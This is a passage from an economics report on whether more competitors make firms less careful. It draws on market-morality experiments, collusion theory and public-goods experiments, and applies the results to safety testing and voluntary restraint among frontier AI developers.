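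Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that Falk and Szech's results should be read in exactly the opposite way. A more specific problem was that people deciding alone chose once, while traders played ten rounds, and Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each seller accepted in any of them. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of trading from the effect of repetition. In their Zurich experiment, 404 people could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The table gives the share who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

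| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Deciding alone** | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| **Trading in pairs** | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Falk and Szech in effect compared the top left cell with the bottom right one, and that comparison gives almost the same gap here as they found. With the number of rounds held constant, trading made no significant difference. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead of the lowest, the ten-round figures were both about 57 percent. Repetition had made people less strict, possibly because they felt that one good deed excused a later lapse. This undermines the claim that markets corrupt people, but it has little bearing on replacement, because in a pair either person could save the donation by refusing.

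Falk and colleagues tested replacement more directly, by removing the market and changing the number of people deciding. In one condition, 124 people each decided whether to take €10 and let one mouse die. In the other, 128 people decided in groups of eight, without communicating, and if anyone took the €10, all eight of the group's mice died. The share taking the money was 46.0 percent among people deciding alone and 58.6 percent among those in groups. The evidence for this difference is modest (*p* = 0.04), and the figures for people deciding alone exactly match those from the 2013 experiment, so the two studies may share that group. However, a second experiment found a similar effect with new participants, who could take €10 or let €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. The share taking the money rose from 39.7 to 58.3 percent.

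For many participants this was a stag hunt, in which refusing is worthwhile only if the others refuse too. For example, a participant might feel the deaths of the eight mice as a loss worth €20. If *p* is the probability that the other seven all refuse, her expected loss from refusing is €20(1 − *p*), while her loss from taking the money is always €20 − €10 = €10. So she refuses only if *p* is more than one half.

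Participants greatly overestimated *p*. About half of those in the mouse groups put it above 10 percent. Given how often people actually refused, the chance that seven strangers would all refuse was about 0.2 percent. In the charity experiment, where people unexpectedly got to choose a second time, a further 12.5 percent of the group members took the money after seeing the first outcome. People deciding alone hardly changed their choices. In a third version, group members chose in turn, knowing what those before them had done. In the first round, about 95 percent of those who chose after someone had destroyed the donation took the money. Those who chose first behaved much like people deciding alone in that round, but 77 percent of them took the money in the second.

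In the mouse groups, 17.9 percent of the participants who were certain that their choice would make no difference still refused the money. Falk and colleagues estimate that about 14 percent of people were deontologists, meaning that they would refuse whatever the odds of making a difference.

The groups of eight killed every mouse, while people deciding alone killed 46 percent. Most of that gap arises because all eight people had to refuse for a mouse to survive. If group members had been as willing to refuse as people deciding alone, all eight would have refused less than 1 percent of the time (0.54⁸ is about 0.007). Similarly, when one willing supplier is enough to cause harm, adding suppliers makes the harm more likely even if their scruples stay the same. The excuse that someone else would do it anyway increases the likelihood further by making each supplier a little more willing.

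Social norms may limit how far people use the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. In a 2017 working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir reported that people did not use the excuse where a norm clearly marked the selfish act as immoral, but were more inclined to where no such norm existed. In the published version (2023), they wrote only that the data were "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm has this effect. Norms about a new technology are often unsettled, which would leave more room for the excuse.

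### Experiments with buyers and competition

In the experiments with mice and donations, nobody could pay extra for a harmless product. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) describes a laboratory market that allowed this. Sellers chose between a cheap product that took money from a third person and a costlier one that did not. About 45 percent of the products traded were harmless, although people who cared only about money would have traded only the cheap one. The share stayed stable as participants gained experience. Harmless products sold at higher prices, but the difference did not cover their whole extra cost, so buyers and sellers shared it.

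Bartling, Weber and Yao also ran a version with stronger competition among sellers, and the added competition did not reduce concern for the third parties. This comes closer than the mouse experiments to showing how more competition affects sellers who set their own prices. Culture mattered more than the level of competition. When they repeated the experiment in China, harmful products made up a significantly larger share of trade than in Switzerland, although people in the two countries showed similar concern for others outside the market.

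One experiment is weak evidence when so many designs are possible. For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) therefore invited research teams to design their own tests, and ran 45 of them online with 18,123 participants. In one, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and could earn a bonus by reporting more than a rival. In another, people competed for a £10 prize and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

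On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 of a standard deviation, less than half of what researchers usually call a small effect (0.2). Results differed between designs far more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues calculated that a single design picked at random could plausibly find anything from a moderate harm (−0.48) to a moderate benefit (+0.31). Each team compared a competitive condition with a control condition, so the average doesn't show the effect of adding a fourth or fifth competitor.

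### When competition should erode ethics

*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Andrei Shleifer, 2004) examines five practices that critics often blame on greed: child labour, bribery, excessive executive pay, manipulation of company earnings, and commercial activity by universities. It argues that competition can spread each practice even among people who dislike it. If bribing a customs officer lowers a firm's costs, honest firms have to charge more than dishonest ones and lose their customers. But Shleifer expected the long-run effect to be more favourable, because competition makes societies richer and richer people can give more weight to how firms behave.

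*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) points out that although competition makes it easier to lose customers, it also makes each customer less profitable, so losing one matters less. Under certain conditions, the two effects cancel exactly.

For example, suppose a firm with 1,000 customers is considering a safeguard that protects strangers, and its customers dislike the safeguard as much as a 10-cent price rise. If the firm has set its price to maximize profit, a small rise gains it almost nothing, because the extra money from customers who stay, here about $100, equals the profit lost on those who leave. If the firm makes $20 on each customer, a 10-cent rise must therefore drive away five of them. If strong competition has cut the margin to $5, the same rise must drive away twenty.

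The safeguard drives away the same customers as the price rise would, but brings in no extra money. The firm loses 5 customers worth $20 each in the first market and 20 worth $5 each in the second, so the safeguard costs it $100 in either market. If the firm values protecting strangers at 20 cents per customer, or $200 in all, it adopts the safeguard in both.

This *irrelevance result* holds for a wide range of moral preferences, including those of people who use the replacement argument. It also holds under Cournot competition. But it depends on three conditions, each of which can fail.

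This result holds only if firms are free to change their prices. Suppose a regulator has fixed the price so that the margin is $20 no matter how strong competition is. The safeguard still costs $100 where five customers would leave, but it costs 20 × $20 = $400 where twenty would leave. The same firm now adopts it in the first market and drops it in the second. *Incentives and Ethics*, an earlier version of Tirole and Dewatripont's work, gives medicine, app stores and franchises as areas where suppliers often cannot choose their fees. If customers like the safeguard, the effect reverses. A firm that adopts it in the more competitive market then gains twenty customers worth $20 each, so stronger competition makes it more careful.

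A firm may also be unable to cut its price because it cannot sell below cost for long. With a margin of 5 cents, it cannot offer customers a 10-cent discount to make up for the safeguard. This limit affects the most scrupulous firms first. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when competition is intense and customers prefer the less ethical product, every supplier behaves like the least ethical one. In their model, a single profit-seeking entrant has this effect even on a market made up entirely of non-profits. The kind of firm that enters can therefore matter more than the number already there. Workers who accept lower pay to be at a responsible company, and investors who accept lower returns, still have an effect because they reduce that company's costs.

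The result also assumes that the cost of behaving well rises in proportion to sales. This is true of a check on every answer an AI model gives, but not of a round of testing before release. In the earlier Cournot example, each of two firms makes 30 units, and each of ten makes about 8. A test that costs 60 therefore costs 2 per unit for the larger firms and more than 7 for the smaller ones. Firms that value the harm prevented at 3 per unit would run the test in a market of two and skip it in a market of ten. This effect arises because adding firms usually makes each one smaller. Competition that comes from firms' products becoming more alike would not have this effect, since it need not make any firm smaller.

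Finally, firms must weigh the harm they do by its size. Some managers may instead care about keeping a rule, and get the same satisfaction from keeping it whether they sell to a hundred people or a million. For them, the effect of competition depends on whether it makes each firm larger or smaller. If a fixed number of customers is divided among more firms, each firm has less to gain by breaking the rule, so competition makes these managers behave better.

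### When customers can go somewhere laxer

Vehicle emissions testing is close to the case of a fixed price and customers who dislike care. In many places, private garages do the testing, and a driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel (2013), covers 28 million tests at more than 11,000 American facilities. Pricing rules limited what garages could charge, so they had less scope to compete on price. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. A strict garage therefore loses business, and the replacement argument also applies, since a driver it turns away can try another garage.

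Credit ratings raise a similar problem, because the company selling a bond usually pays for the rating and wants it to be high. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business for decades, until Fitch became a serious competitor. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as Fitch gained market share, the other two agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

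This is a rare case of a market going from roughly two firms to three, but the evidence is disputed. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and those industries may have differed in other ways. When Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang (2015) allowed for such differences in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

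In English hospitals, competition had the opposite effect from the one Bennett and his colleagues found in garages. From 2006 the government let patients choose between hospitals and paid each hospital a fixed price per treatment. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper's *Death by Market Power* (2013) compared hospitals that had many potential rivals nearby with those that had few, before and after the change. Where hospitals had more potential rivals nearby, death rates fell and patients went home sooner, without higher spending. Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts this result when prices are fixed and customers want the careful product.

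An earlier reform of the same hospitals went worse. In the 1990s, public bodies bought care on patients' behalf, and hospitals could compete on price. *Competition and Quality* (Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage, 2008) found that hospitals facing more competition cut their waiting times, but more of their heart-attack patients died. Buyers could see waiting times, but nobody published hospitals' death rates, so competition rewarded hospitals for shorter waits and not for keeping patients alive.

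These results depend largely on whether the customer wants the careful product, can recognise it, and suffers the harm from carelessness.

| Market | Does the customer want care? | Can the customer recognise it? | Who bears most of the harm? | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | No, if the car might fail | Yes | People who breathe the air | Less care |
| Credit ratings | No, if the rating might be low | Yes | Investors | Less care, though disputed |
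| English hospitals, 1990s | Yes | Only in part | Patients | Shorter waits, more deaths |
| English hospitals, after 2006 | Yes | Better than before | Patients | More care |

The three do not always go together. Someone addicted to painkillers is harmed by an easy prescription but may still look for a doctor who gives one. Some buyers will pay to protect strangers, as many did in Bartling, Weber and Yao's laboratory market.

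An AI model can be careful in some ways and careless in others. A business will notice if a coding model keeps breaking its software, and will switch to a more reliable one. It is much less likely to notice, or to lose anything, if the same model helps someone else attack a hospital's computers. Adding developers would therefore tend to make models more reliable for customers, but would also put pressure on developers to take less care to prevent harm to others, unless customers, staff, investors or the law penalize them for it.

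## How the number of firms affects cooperation that rests on repeated dealings

A firm that would lose too much by being careful alone may try to get its rivals to be careful too. The firms may have no contract, either because no court would enforce one or because they never discussed the matter. But if they expect to deal with one another for years, each has something to lose by becoming less careful, because the others can do the same in response.

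Economists have mostly studied this kind of cooperation in price agreements, where the public is better off if cooperation fails. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), written for the European Commission, sets out the theory of how firms keep prices high without agreeing to, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its own. Much of this reasoning also applies to an agreement among AI developers to be careful.

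### The threat that holds an agreement together

A *trigger strategy* is a plan to cooperate until somebody cheats and then to retaliate, in the simplest version forever. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, a firm gets 3 if both are careful, 4 if it rushes alone and 1 if both rush. If its rival follows the simplest trigger strategy, a firm can get 3 in every round, or 4 once and 1 in every round after that. A payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ), so a firm does at least as well by staying careful if 3/(1 − δ) is at least 4 + δ/(1 − δ), which means δ must be at least one third. The threat is believable because once everyone else is rushing, a firm does best to rush as well.

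To see the effect of *n*, suppose *n* firms sell the same product and together earn π per period at a high price. Each gets π/*n*. A firm that cuts its price slightly takes every customer and earns the whole of π for one period. Its rivals then cut their prices to cost, as in Bertrand's model, and nobody makes a profit again. Keeping the price high pays if π/(*n*(1 − δ)) is at least π, which simplifies to

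δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The threshold is 0.50 for two firms and 0.67 for three. An extra firm makes cooperation harder because each firm has less to lose by defecting and more to gain. If π is 60, each of two firms risks 30 per period to gain an extra 30 once, while each of three firms risks only 20 per period to gain an extra 40 once.

Rivals cannot respond to cheating they have not noticed. If the cheat keeps the whole market for *k* periods before they retaliate, the condition becomes

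δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

What matters is therefore how much a firm cares about the time when retaliation would begin.

Cheating pays less in Cournot competition, because a firm that expands its output also lowers the price it gets. In the earlier Cournot example, three firms acting together would make 15 units each and earn 675 each. If two of them stick to 15, the third does best by making 30, which earns it 900. Retaliation here means going back to the ordinary Cournot outcome, where each earns 506. The cheat therefore gains 225 once and loses 169 in every later period. For *n* firms, the threshold is

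δ ≥ (*n* + 1)²/((*n* + 1)² + 4*n*)

| Number of firms | Price competition, retaliation after 1 period | Price competition, retaliation after 4 periods | Cournot competition, retaliation after 1 period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

Going from two firms to ten raises the threshold by 0.40 in the first column but by only 0.22 under Cournot competition, so the effect of *n* depends a good deal on the kind of market. A delay in retaliation can matter more than *n*. Five firms that retaliate after one period need less patience than two firms that retaliate after four.

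### Whether the future arrives

Ordinary interest rates rarely prevent firms from meeting these thresholds. If δ reflected only an interest rate of 10 percent a year, two firms could cooperate even if retaliation took seven years to begin. Three firms could tolerate a delay of about four years, five firms a little over two years, and ten firms about one year.

A bigger problem is that the market may change before anyone can retaliate. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if an outsider's invention has a probability ρ of wiping out all the existing firms in each period, the effect is the same as multiplying δ by 1 − ρ. If ρ is 0.1, two firms need a δ of at least 0.56 to sustain cooperation, and five need 0.89. Ten firms would need a δ of 1, which means no impatience at all. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that antitrust authorities need to worry less about collusion in markets driven by innovation.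 The same reasoning implies that voluntary restraint in AI is harder to sustain. A belief that AGI is near had a similar effect in the RAND model.

Growth works in the other direction, because it makes future profits larger than today's. If profits grow by 50 percent each period, three firms need a δ of only 0.44. But growth also attracts entrants. Suppose that in each period an entrant appears with probability μ and drives the price down to cost for that period. Two firms then need a δ of at least 1/(2 − μ). If μ is one half, this is 0.67, the same as with a permanent third firm. A few frontier developers with an active competitive fringe may therefore find it as hard to cooperate as a larger group would.

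### Finding and punishing the cheat

Firms often have to guess whether anyone has cheated. In Ivaldi and colleagues' version of a 1984 model by Edward Green and Robert Porter, two firms each see only their own sales, and in some periods demand vanishes. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand vanished or its rival undercut it. If it always blamed bad luck, its rival could cheat safely. So both firms start a price war after every bad period and continue it just long enough to make cheating unprofitable. This means they sometimes fight when nobody has cheated, and if demand vanishes at least half the time, even an endless price war would not deter cheating. In a market of five, each firm would have four rivals to suspect instead of one.

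A price war hurts the firms that kept to the agreement as well as any that broke it. Sonntag and Zizzo (2014), in *Institutional Authority and Collusion*, give this as one reason why larger groups find collusion harder. Another is that a single firm's price becomes a weaker signal that it wants to cooperate. Some firms have found ways to target their retaliation at one company. In a European court case, Compagnie Maritime Belge, shipping companies were accused of chartering "fighting ships" to compete directly with the ships of a chosen company.

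Roux and Thöni (2015), in *Collusion among many firms*, tested punishment aimed at individual firms in laboratory markets of two, four, six and eight firms. Such punishment increased collusion in markets of every size, and among markets with more than two firms, the increase was greater in the larger ones. This suggests that large groups have trouble cooperating partly because their usual punishment hits everyone.

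### Unequal firms

The formulas so far assume equal firms. In the price-cutting example, a firm with a share *s* of the profit needs a δ of at least 1 − *s* to keep to the agreement. If three firms have shares of 45, 45 and 10 percent, the smallest needs at least 0.90, the same as each of ten equal firms. Adding a small firm can therefore weaken an agreement more than the increase in *n* alone would.

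Patient firms may be able to buy the cooperation of a less patient one by giving it a larger share of the profit. In an example from Ivaldi and colleagues, two firms have a discount factor (δ) of 0.8 and a third cares much less about the future. The two patient firms will each cooperate for as little as 20 percent of the profit, so they can offer the third up to 60 percent, which is enough if its δ is at least 0.4. A firm with much lower costs than its rivals is also hard to keep in an agreement, because it could still make money in a price war.

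Cooperation is easier to sustain when the same firms meet in more than one market. Three firms with a δ of 0.6 could not sustain cooperation by sharing a single market equally, since that requires a δ of at least 0.67. But if two of them also have a second market of the same size to themselves, they can give the third firm 40 percent of the first market. That larger share gives the third firm just enough reason to cooperate. The other two also have just enough reason, because a firm that cheated would lose its profit in both markets.

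### Why possible does not mean likely

If firms are patient enough, cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is rushing. A firm that expects all the others to rush in every round does best to rush too, however much it cares about the future.

There are usually many more equilibria between these two. Roughly, a *folk theorem* states that if players are patient enough, an equilibrium exists for almost any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure against hostile opponents. The name comes from game theorists knowing the result before anyone published it. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a general version in 1986.

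In the payoff table, a firm can always secure at least 1 by rushing. If both firms were careful, each would get 3. If they took turns rushing, each would average 2. Firm 1 could also always be careful while Firm 2 rushed every other round, in which case Firm 1 would average 1.5 and Firm 2 would average 3.5. Firm 1 would get the worse deal, but it would still do better than if both firms always rushed.

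Firms can therefore agree that cooperation is better than a rush and still fail to settle its terms. Even a simple understanding leaves room for dispute. For example, Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether firms that want to avoid upsetting their competitors must give up only price cuts, or quality improvements as well. They found little economic research on whether such questions become harder to settle as the number of firms grows, though it seems obvious that they would. The theory also does not predict which equilibrium firms will end up in, so economists have turned to experiments to find out.

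### How many is too many in the laboratory

In a typical experiment, students act as firms, set prices or quantities over many rounds, and are paid according to their profits. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001; final version 2004) reviewed earlier Cournot experiments and added new ones with two to five firms. Pairs colluded to some extent. Groups of three produced about as much as Cournot's model predicts for firms acting independently. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced at least that much.

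Researchers took longer to establish whether three firms collude more than four. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (Horstmann, 2016), a doctoral thesis, found that three firms and four were equally competitive. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018), a later published study, combined a review of earlier experiments with two new ones involving 368 participants. It found that collusion fell from two firms to three and again from three to four, whether firms chose prices or quantities.

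*Tacit Collusion* (Engel, 2015) put experimental results from 140 papers on a common scale, where 0 is the fully competitive outcome and 100 is the outcome that maximises the firms' joint profit. In a 1963 experiment with three firms, a total output of 60 units would have scored 0 and 30 units would have scored 100. Total output averaged 48.1 units, a score of about 40. Firms acting independently, as in Cournot's model, would have produced 45 units and scored 50. A market can therefore score well above zero even when its firms compete harder than Cournot's model predicts.

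Most experiments last a few dozen rounds, and longer ones can end differently. Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran Cournot markets for 1,200 short periods. Play was very competitive for the first 50 periods, but then output began to fall. Pairs reached almost full collusion, and groups of three also colluded substantially. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran groups of four for 1,200 periods, none became permanently collusive. Three firms may therefore be able to learn to cooperate if they have long enough, but AI developers will not have 1,200 model releases in which to learn.

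Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, tested why the number of firms matters. With the usual payoffs, they found more collusion between two firms than among four, as earlier studies had. They then changed the payoffs so that a firm's gain from colluding, and its gain from cheating, stayed the same whether the market had two, three or four firms. With these payoffs, the number of firms had no effect on average output or profit. Outside the laboratory, adding a firm normally changes those gains, so the number of firms still matters. But the result suggests that it matters mainly because it changes what each firm stands to gain or lose, and a fine or a subsidy can change that without changing the number of firms.

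### What talking adds

The firms in these experiments mostly could not communicate. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, compared markets with and without communication, using 168 students. In each round, the firm with the lowest price sold to all 300 customers, who would each pay up to 100, and production cost nothing. In the main experiment, groups played one series of rounds without messages, then a second in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round. Their promises were not binding.

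| Number of firms | Average selling price without talk | Average selling price with talk | Chance that a price below 99 returned to 100 in the next round, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 19% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 9% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 4% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 1% |

More firms meant lower prices in both conditions, and talking raised prices in all 24 groups. Eight firms that could talk kept prices slightly higher than two firms that could not. The last column shows that larger groups hardly ever restored an agreement once it had broken down, even though they could discuss it before every round.

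The theory predicted the direction of these results much better than their size. After the twentieth round, each series continued with a probability of 5/6, or 0.83, which serves as δ. By the 1 − 1/*n* formula, collusion was possible for two or four firms, only just possible for six, and impossible for eight. Yet prices averaged 6 among four firms that did not talk and 55 among eight firms that did.

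Talking also raised prices after firms could no longer talk. Six other groups of four firms could talk in the first series but not in the second. Their average price in the second was 67, compared with 6 for groups of four that had not yet talked. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six groups of each kind and they differed widely. But practice alone does not explain the gap, because groups of four that played two series without talking still charged less than 6 on average in the second.

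Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, ran a later Cournot experiment with two, four and six firms. They found that the number of firms made no significant difference once the firms could talk to each other.

The effect of communication on prices also depends on what firms tell each other. Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2020), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, found that prices rose substantially when firms could make unenforceable statements about their plans, but only slightly when they could exchange verifiable information about their past conduct.

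These results help explain why large groups of firms often form cartels, even though theory suggests they should find it hardest to collude. Fonseca and Normann cite a 1970 study by Richard Posner, in which many of the cartels were in industries that were not highly concentrated, and a 1974 study by Hay and Kelley, which found many cases of larger groups conspiring. One explanation is that two firms can often keep prices up without talking, so they have less reason to risk a fine. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, talking raised the price by 43 for two firms and by 75 for four.

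### From prices to safety

A safety agreement can be easier to sustain among many firms than a price agreement. A firm that undercuts its rivals takes their customers, so it gains more when it has more rivals. A developer that skips a round of testing may save only the cost of the test. If neither its gain from cheating nor its loss from retaliation changes with *n*, the required δ does not rise with *n*. But if skipping the test lets it release first and win its rivals' customers, its incentives are close to those of the price-cutting firm.

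How people see the situation may also help them cooperate. Engel reports an experiment in which participants who knew they were competing in a market cooperated less than others playing for the same payoffs. Managers who see testing as a shared duty might therefore keep an agreement they would break if they saw it as a business deal.

Safety testing is harder to monitor than prices. Anyone can look up what a developer charges, but outsiders cannot easily tell how thoroughly it tested a model or whether it ignored the results. Ivaldi and colleagues consider collusion over research and development "very unlikely" because projects are uncertain, take a long time and are hard for rivals to observe. Safety research has all three features. Breaches take even longer to detect when a developer keeps its strongest model for internal use. The access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators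 could shorten the delay. If three firms could detect a breach after one period instead of four, the δ they need would fall from 0.90 to 0.67, a larger drop than if one of the three firms left the market.

Developers could instead agree to limit something easier to see, such as how many data centres they build. But a developer that breaks such an agreement still has the extra data centre after its rivals find out. Ivaldi and colleagues cite Kai-Uwe Kühn's analysis for a paper industry merger case, which found no scope for collusion over capacity if demand is constant and capacity never wears out. If demand grows quickly or equipment soon becomes obsolete, firms have to keep investing, which gives them more chances to retaliate. Demand for AI chips is growing quickly and the chips soon become obsolete, so limits on computing capacity may be easier to sustain than limits on paper mills.

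Retaliation over safety also endangers the public, because the firms that had been careful start to rush as well. A better punishment would affect only the firm that broke its word, as in Roux and Thöni's experiment. Developers could, for example, stop sharing safety research with that firm.

Finally, one breach may settle the matter for good. A trigger strategy works only if the cheat still has something to fear afterwards. Suppose that a firm that cheats has a probability *r* of gaining a lead that nobody can ever close, in which case it keeps all of π from then on. Otherwise its rivals retaliate as before. Cooperation then requires

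δ ≥ (1 − 1/*n*)/(1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.2, two firms need a δ of 0.63, three need 0.83 and five would need 1. Once *r* reaches 1/*n*, no amount of patience is enough, because a firm that cooperates gets 1/*n* of the profit for good, while a firm that cheats has at least a 1/*n* chance of getting all of it.

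## Shared risk and shared safety research as the number of firms grows

A developer that skips a safety test may endanger its rivals as well as the public, while one that publishes a good safety method helps them. The number of firms therefore matters even if they never retaliate against one another. Whether more firms make the industry safer depends on how their safety efforts combine.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished several ways individual contributions can determine the supply of a public good. Economists had usually assumed that the supply is the *sum* of all contributions, as when neighbours give money for a park. Under the *weakest-link* rule, it equals the smallest contribution. If each landowner on a low-lying island builds a stretch of the sea wall, everyone's protection depends on the lowest stretch. Under the *best-shot* rule, only the largest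 contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine and one success is enough.

### When everyone's efforts add up

Suppose an AI accident would cost the whole industry customers and bring new restrictions, and each unit of safety work, whichever firm does it, reduces that expected loss by *H*. If *n* equal firms share the loss, each gains *H*/*n* from a unit of safety work. Let *s* units cost a firm *s*²/2, so that each further unit costs more than the one before. A firm acting alone chooses *s* to maximise

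(*H*/*n*)*s* − *s*²/2

The next unit costs about *s*, so the firm stops at *s* = *H*/*n*. If the firms chose together, they would count the whole gain, and each would do *H* units.

With *H* = 12, a monopolist does 12 units of safety research, each of three firms does 4, and each of ten does 1.2. The total in this model is 12 in every case. Extra firms could raise it, but free riding prevents that. If the firms acted together, they would do 12 units each, for a total of 36 with three firms and 120 with ten. Even then they would ignore harm to outsiders. If each unit also saved the public 20, the best amount would be 32 per firm.

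The economist Mancur Olson made the pessimistic view of large groups famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), writing that "the larger the group, the less it will further" its common interests. Each member of a larger group gets a smaller share of the benefit, so any one member is less likely to gain enough to provide the good alone. Olson also noticed that large members tend to do much of the work that benefits small ones. If four firms bear 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent of the loss, the largest does 8.4 of the 12 units of work. A few firms may therefore find it worthwhile to do work that everyone uses. However, as *The Free Rider Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they cannot punish free riders by stopping without hurting themselves.

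Olson's conclusion is weaker if each firm's benefit does not shrink as more firms share it, as with a published safety tool. If each firm gains a fixed amount *h* per unit of safety work, each does *h* units however many firms there are, so total safety work grows as firms are added.

### Large groups in public goods experiments

Experimenters have tried to separate the effect of group size from the effect of a smaller benefit to each member. In a typical experiment, each person divides some tokens between a private account, where a token earns 1 cent, and a group account that pays every member. If the *return* is 0.30, a token in the group account pays 0.3 cents to each member, including the giver. In a group of ten, giving a token costs the giver 0.7 cents and earns the group 3 cents in total.

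*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of four and ten. The larger groups gave less when their size came with a lower return on contributions, but not when the return was the same. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) added groups of 40 and 100, in 87 experiments with 1,908 students. At a return of 0.30, the groups of 40 and 100 gave more than the groups of four and ten. At 0.75, size made no clear difference.

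This contradicts the idea that a group's large size alone prevents cooperation, but Olson was also thinking of groups in which each member gains very little. When Isaac and colleagues lowered the return to 0.03 in groups of 40, contributions fell substantially over ten rounds.

Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, tested that case more thoroughly by linking laboratories at four German universities, with 2,840 participants. Groups of 60 and 100, with returns of 0.02 or 0.04, provided the public good about as well as groups of eight with a return of 0.25. But within the large groups, cutting the return from 0.04 to 0.02 sharply reduced giving. Weimann and colleagues suggest that people give when the benefit of giving together is obvious. In a group of 60, each euro given earns the group €2.40 at a return of 0.04, but €1.20 at 0.02.

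Other designs give mixed results. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* held the group's total return fixed as its size grew, which corresponds to *H*/*n*. Groups of 20 cooperated less than groups of four, but groups of 40 did not. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2015) found that larger groups cooperated more in a public goods game and less in a prisoner's dilemma with many players. *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* (Capraro and Barcelo, 2015) found that middle-sized groups cooperated most when the benefits of cooperation rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

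Olson was therefore too pessimistic about people in large groups, at least when they are students playing for small sums. Managers who answer to investors may behave more like the firms in the formula. The experiments also provide little evidence about going from three players to five, which is more relevant to frontier developers.

### When one careless firm is enough

Suppose each firm has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone, and the chances are independent. The probability of at least one disaster is

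1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

or 5.9 percent with three firms and 18.3 percent with ten. To keep the total at 2 percent, each of ten firms would have to cut its own risk to about 0.2 percent.

This is close to Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, except that every firm's care makes some difference. If one of three firms has a 20 percent chance of causing the disaster and the others have 2 percent each, the total risk is 23 percent. If the two careful firms eliminated their own risk, the total would still be 20 percent.

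Developers can also have an incentive to take risks that leave them all worse off. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, part of an online series on modelling AI governance, describes a prisoner's dilemma between two imaginary developers. Each can take a gamble that triples its payoff but has an even chance of leaving everyone with nothing. If both play safe, each gets 1. If only one gambles, on average it gets 1.5 and its rival gets 0.5. If both gamble, each gets 0.75 on average.

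With the same numbers, the average payoff from gambling falls sharply as *n* grows. A single firm gets 1.5 on average from the gamble, so it takes the risk even without rivals. Three firms that all gamble average 0.375 each, and ten average 0.003. Yet a firm still gets 50 percent more on average by gambling than by playing safe, however many rivals it has and whatever they do. If all ten firms gamble, ruin is almost certain, and no firm can prevent it by declining alone.

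### The unilateralist's curse

Having more firms can also lead to more mistakes, even when every firm means well. Suppose several developers have similar models and each is considering whether to release the weights, which nobody can take back. Each wants to release them only if this would benefit the world. If release would be harmful, it still happens if just one developer wrongly thinks it would be beneficial. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Their historical examples include Thomas Austin, one of many people who could have released rabbits in Australia. He thought that a few could do little harm, and in 1859 he released a dozen or two.

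If each of *n* firms has a probability *p* of making the mistake, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the true value of acting is −1, and each agent's estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent acts wrongly 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is 40 percent with three agents, about 50 percent with four, and 82 percent with ten.

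A firm can correct for this by asking what it would believe if it were the only one in favour. If everyone else had looked at the evidence and decided against release, its own estimate would probably be too high. The correction grows with the number of firms. In another of their examples, where the true value is as likely to be positive as negative, each of two agents should act only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is more than 1.

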